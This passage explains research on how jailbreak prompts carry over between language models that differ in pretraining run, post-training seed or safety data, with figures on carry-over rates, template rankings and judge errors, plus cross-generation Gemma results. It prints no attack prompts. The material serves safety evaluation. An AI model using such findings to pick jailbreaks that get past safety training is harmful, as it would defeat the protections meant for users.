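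The researchers also estimated how much each source of chance contributes when one model's measured rates are used to estimate the rates for all models trained on the same data. The middle column below gives their figures. The other two columns follow from these figures, because the variance from sampling answers is inversely proportional to the number of answers.

| Share of the variation between prompts | 1 answer per prompt | 20 answers | 200 answers |
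|---|---|---|---|
| Common to models trained on the same data | 34% | 75.9% | 81% |
| Pretraining run | 7% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Post-training seed | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Draw of words | 58% | 6.4% | 1% |

When a tester samples only one answer per prompt, most of what they see is random variation in sampling. Sampling more answers averages out this variation and measures that model more precisely. It doesn't remove the effect of the pretraining run, so the results are no better at predicting how another identically trained model will behave.

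The dataset matters more for how often jailbreaks work on a model overall. It accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the models' average rates, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. The dataset's share is very uncertain, with an interval from 12 to 70 percent, and it was smaller than the pretraining run's when the researchers used a different judge.

### Losing some jailbreaks and gaining others

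The carry-over rates of 75.0 and 60.9 percent are well above the share of all prompts that had a rate of at least 90 percent on a typical model, which was about 22 percent. A prompt that reaches this level on one model is therefore nearly three times as likely as an average prompt to reach it on another run. Most of the prompts that miss the level on the other run still work. Only about 2 prompts in 1,000 had a rate of at least 90 percent on one model and at most 10 percent on a model from another run.

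Some of the misses are due to random sampling. A prompt with a true non-refusal rate of exactly 90 percent gets at least 18 non-refusals in 20 answers only 68 percent of the time, so even the same model would often miss the cut-off when tested again. Sibling models had opposite results in only one of 240,825 comparisons.

The published shares imply that each model had about 700 prompts with a rate of at least 90 percent. In a typical pair of runs on the same data, the two models had about 420 of these prompts in common, and each had about 270 that the other lacked. If a developer retrains a model from scratch and tests it only on the 700 prompts that worked on the old one, about 270 of them will fall below 90 percent, which looks like progress. But the new model has about 270 others that the developer hasn't tested. The selection effect from the replay experiments therefore affects whole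 models as well as single prompts.

Rankings of jailbreaks are even less dependable. The template with the highest success rate on one model was also the best on its sibling in 67 percent of pairs, but on another run in only 27 percent. Each template's rate came from only 5 to 24 prompts, so small differences between the top templates could easily reverse. Larger leads reversed less often, but a lead of more than 20 percentage points still reversed on another run 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.05 percent between siblings.

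### Running the same seed again

If the pretraining seed determined a model's weaknesses, a developer could recreate them by training again from that seed. Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of one of the base models twice, with exactly the same starting weights and data order. After safety training, models from the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same dataset and far below the 0.985 for siblings. In a separate test, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

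The runs diverged because the arithmetic wasn't repeatable. In a short test of runs with the same seed, nearly all the tables of weights differed by a few parts in a million after one training step. The first full rerun ended with weights 94 percent as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. The researchers didn't isolate the cause, but one candidate is a training step that adds numbers in an unpredictable order, which can change how the sum is rounded. Rounding differences rarely change a finished model's refusals, but over 69,369 training steps they can grow enough to help determine which prompts the model will refuse.

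Chance in training therefore helps determine which weaknesses a model has. A jailbreak can work partly because of that chance and still be highly repeatable on that model, because every attempt uses the same trained weights.

A model's profile is distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run that produced it. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and looked for the most similar profile among the models with the other post-training seed. The closest match came from the same pretraining run all 75 times, and 98 percent of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. When they left a run out of the comparison and tried to identify its dataset, they succeeded in only 24 of 50 cases.

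They also looked for the difference inside the models, using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. For each prompt, they set one model's position along its own refusal direction to match the position of a model from another run. This raised the agreement between the two models' profiles about halfway from the usual level between runs to the level between siblings. Assigning the positions to the wrong prompts moved the profiles further apart. So about half of the difference between runs seems to come from how strongly each prompt triggers refusal, a quantity much like the score gap D in the two-option model. The test covered only models trained on one dataset.

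### What the judge's errors change

By WildGuard's labels, the average non-refusal rate was 0.528. Two of the researchers then audited 400 answers by hand, which lowered the estimate to 0.278. WildGuard had caught nearly all the real non-refusals, but almost half of the answers it flagged were refusals. The 90 percent level in the carry-over figures is based on WildGuard's labels, so some of those prompts must work less often than that.

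The errors could also inflate the agreement between siblings, because siblings write very similar answers and the judge may make the same mistake about both. To check this, the two researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each answer or what the judge had decided. With only three answers per prompt and no correction for noise, they got these correlations:

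| Labels | Siblings | Different runs, same data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.635 | 0.479 |
| Judge | 0.773 | 0.570 |

The correlation drops by about a quarter between the two columns in both rows, so the judge probably didn't create the effect. The size of the effect is less certain, because with the human labels the difference between siblings and separate runs was 0.156, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294.

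It is also unclear whether the result holds for large models. The effect appeared at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, with no consistent trend across sizes, but commercial models are far larger. Testing larger models would be expensive because each size needs several complete pretraining runs. All the models also came from one family and were trained without reinforcement learning, which many developers now use in post-training.

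### From one version to the next

Developers often keep the same base model and change only the post-training. If only the seed changes, the weaknesses stay almost the same, as the sibling models show, although the overall failure rate can change. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, a small Llama model further trained on the same data with five different seeds had harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds on Qwen3-8B and found smaller differences: at most 2.3 percentage points in harmful answers and 8 points in needless refusals. Neither result shows whether the same prompts succeeded.

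Changing the safety data makes much more difference than changing the seed. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training with the same number from other public sources. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from separate runs with the same safety data. The finding that the pretraining run matters most therefore holds only when the post-training stays the same.

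Nearly all of this drop came from one collection of prompts, whose correlation was 0.390. Only the original safety data, not its replacement, included training examples from that collection. The correlation was 0.821 on the templates written by people. These results suggest that safety training mostly changes how a model responds to prompts like its training examples and leaves many of the base model's other weaknesses in place. However, the evidence comes mainly from three base models and one change of data.

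Successive commercial versions can differ in all these ways at once. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an automated search to collect jailbreaks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models, with 7 to 31 billion parameters, and replayed each collection on the other three at temperature zero. The jailbreaks produced harmful answers 12.3 to 33.7 percent of the time on the generation they came from, but 1.4 to 7.9 percent on the others. Requests with no jailbreak succeeded 4.6 to 11.3 percent of the time, so jailbreaks from another generation seem to have worked no better than asking directly, although the two sets had different mixes of requests.

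The contrast between old and new generations is partly a selection effect, because the search kept the prompts that scored best on its own target. The judge's harmful labels are also uncertain, because a larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 it checked. Still, many of the replayed jailbreaks avoided a refusal without producing anything harmful. On Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, 44 to 52 percent of the answers were non-refusals. The carry-over rates that Chang and colleagues report also count non-refusals, so they may overstate how often harmful content carries over.

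Newer versions aren't always safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness rose from one model to the next and then mostly fell back in a minor update. In Mitra's study, jailbreaks from other generations succeeded on Gemma 3 only 4.5 to 6.7 percent of the time, so testing only known prompts would have made it look fairly safe. A new search against Gemma 3 found jailbreaks that succeeded 33.7 percent of the time, the highest rate of the four generations.
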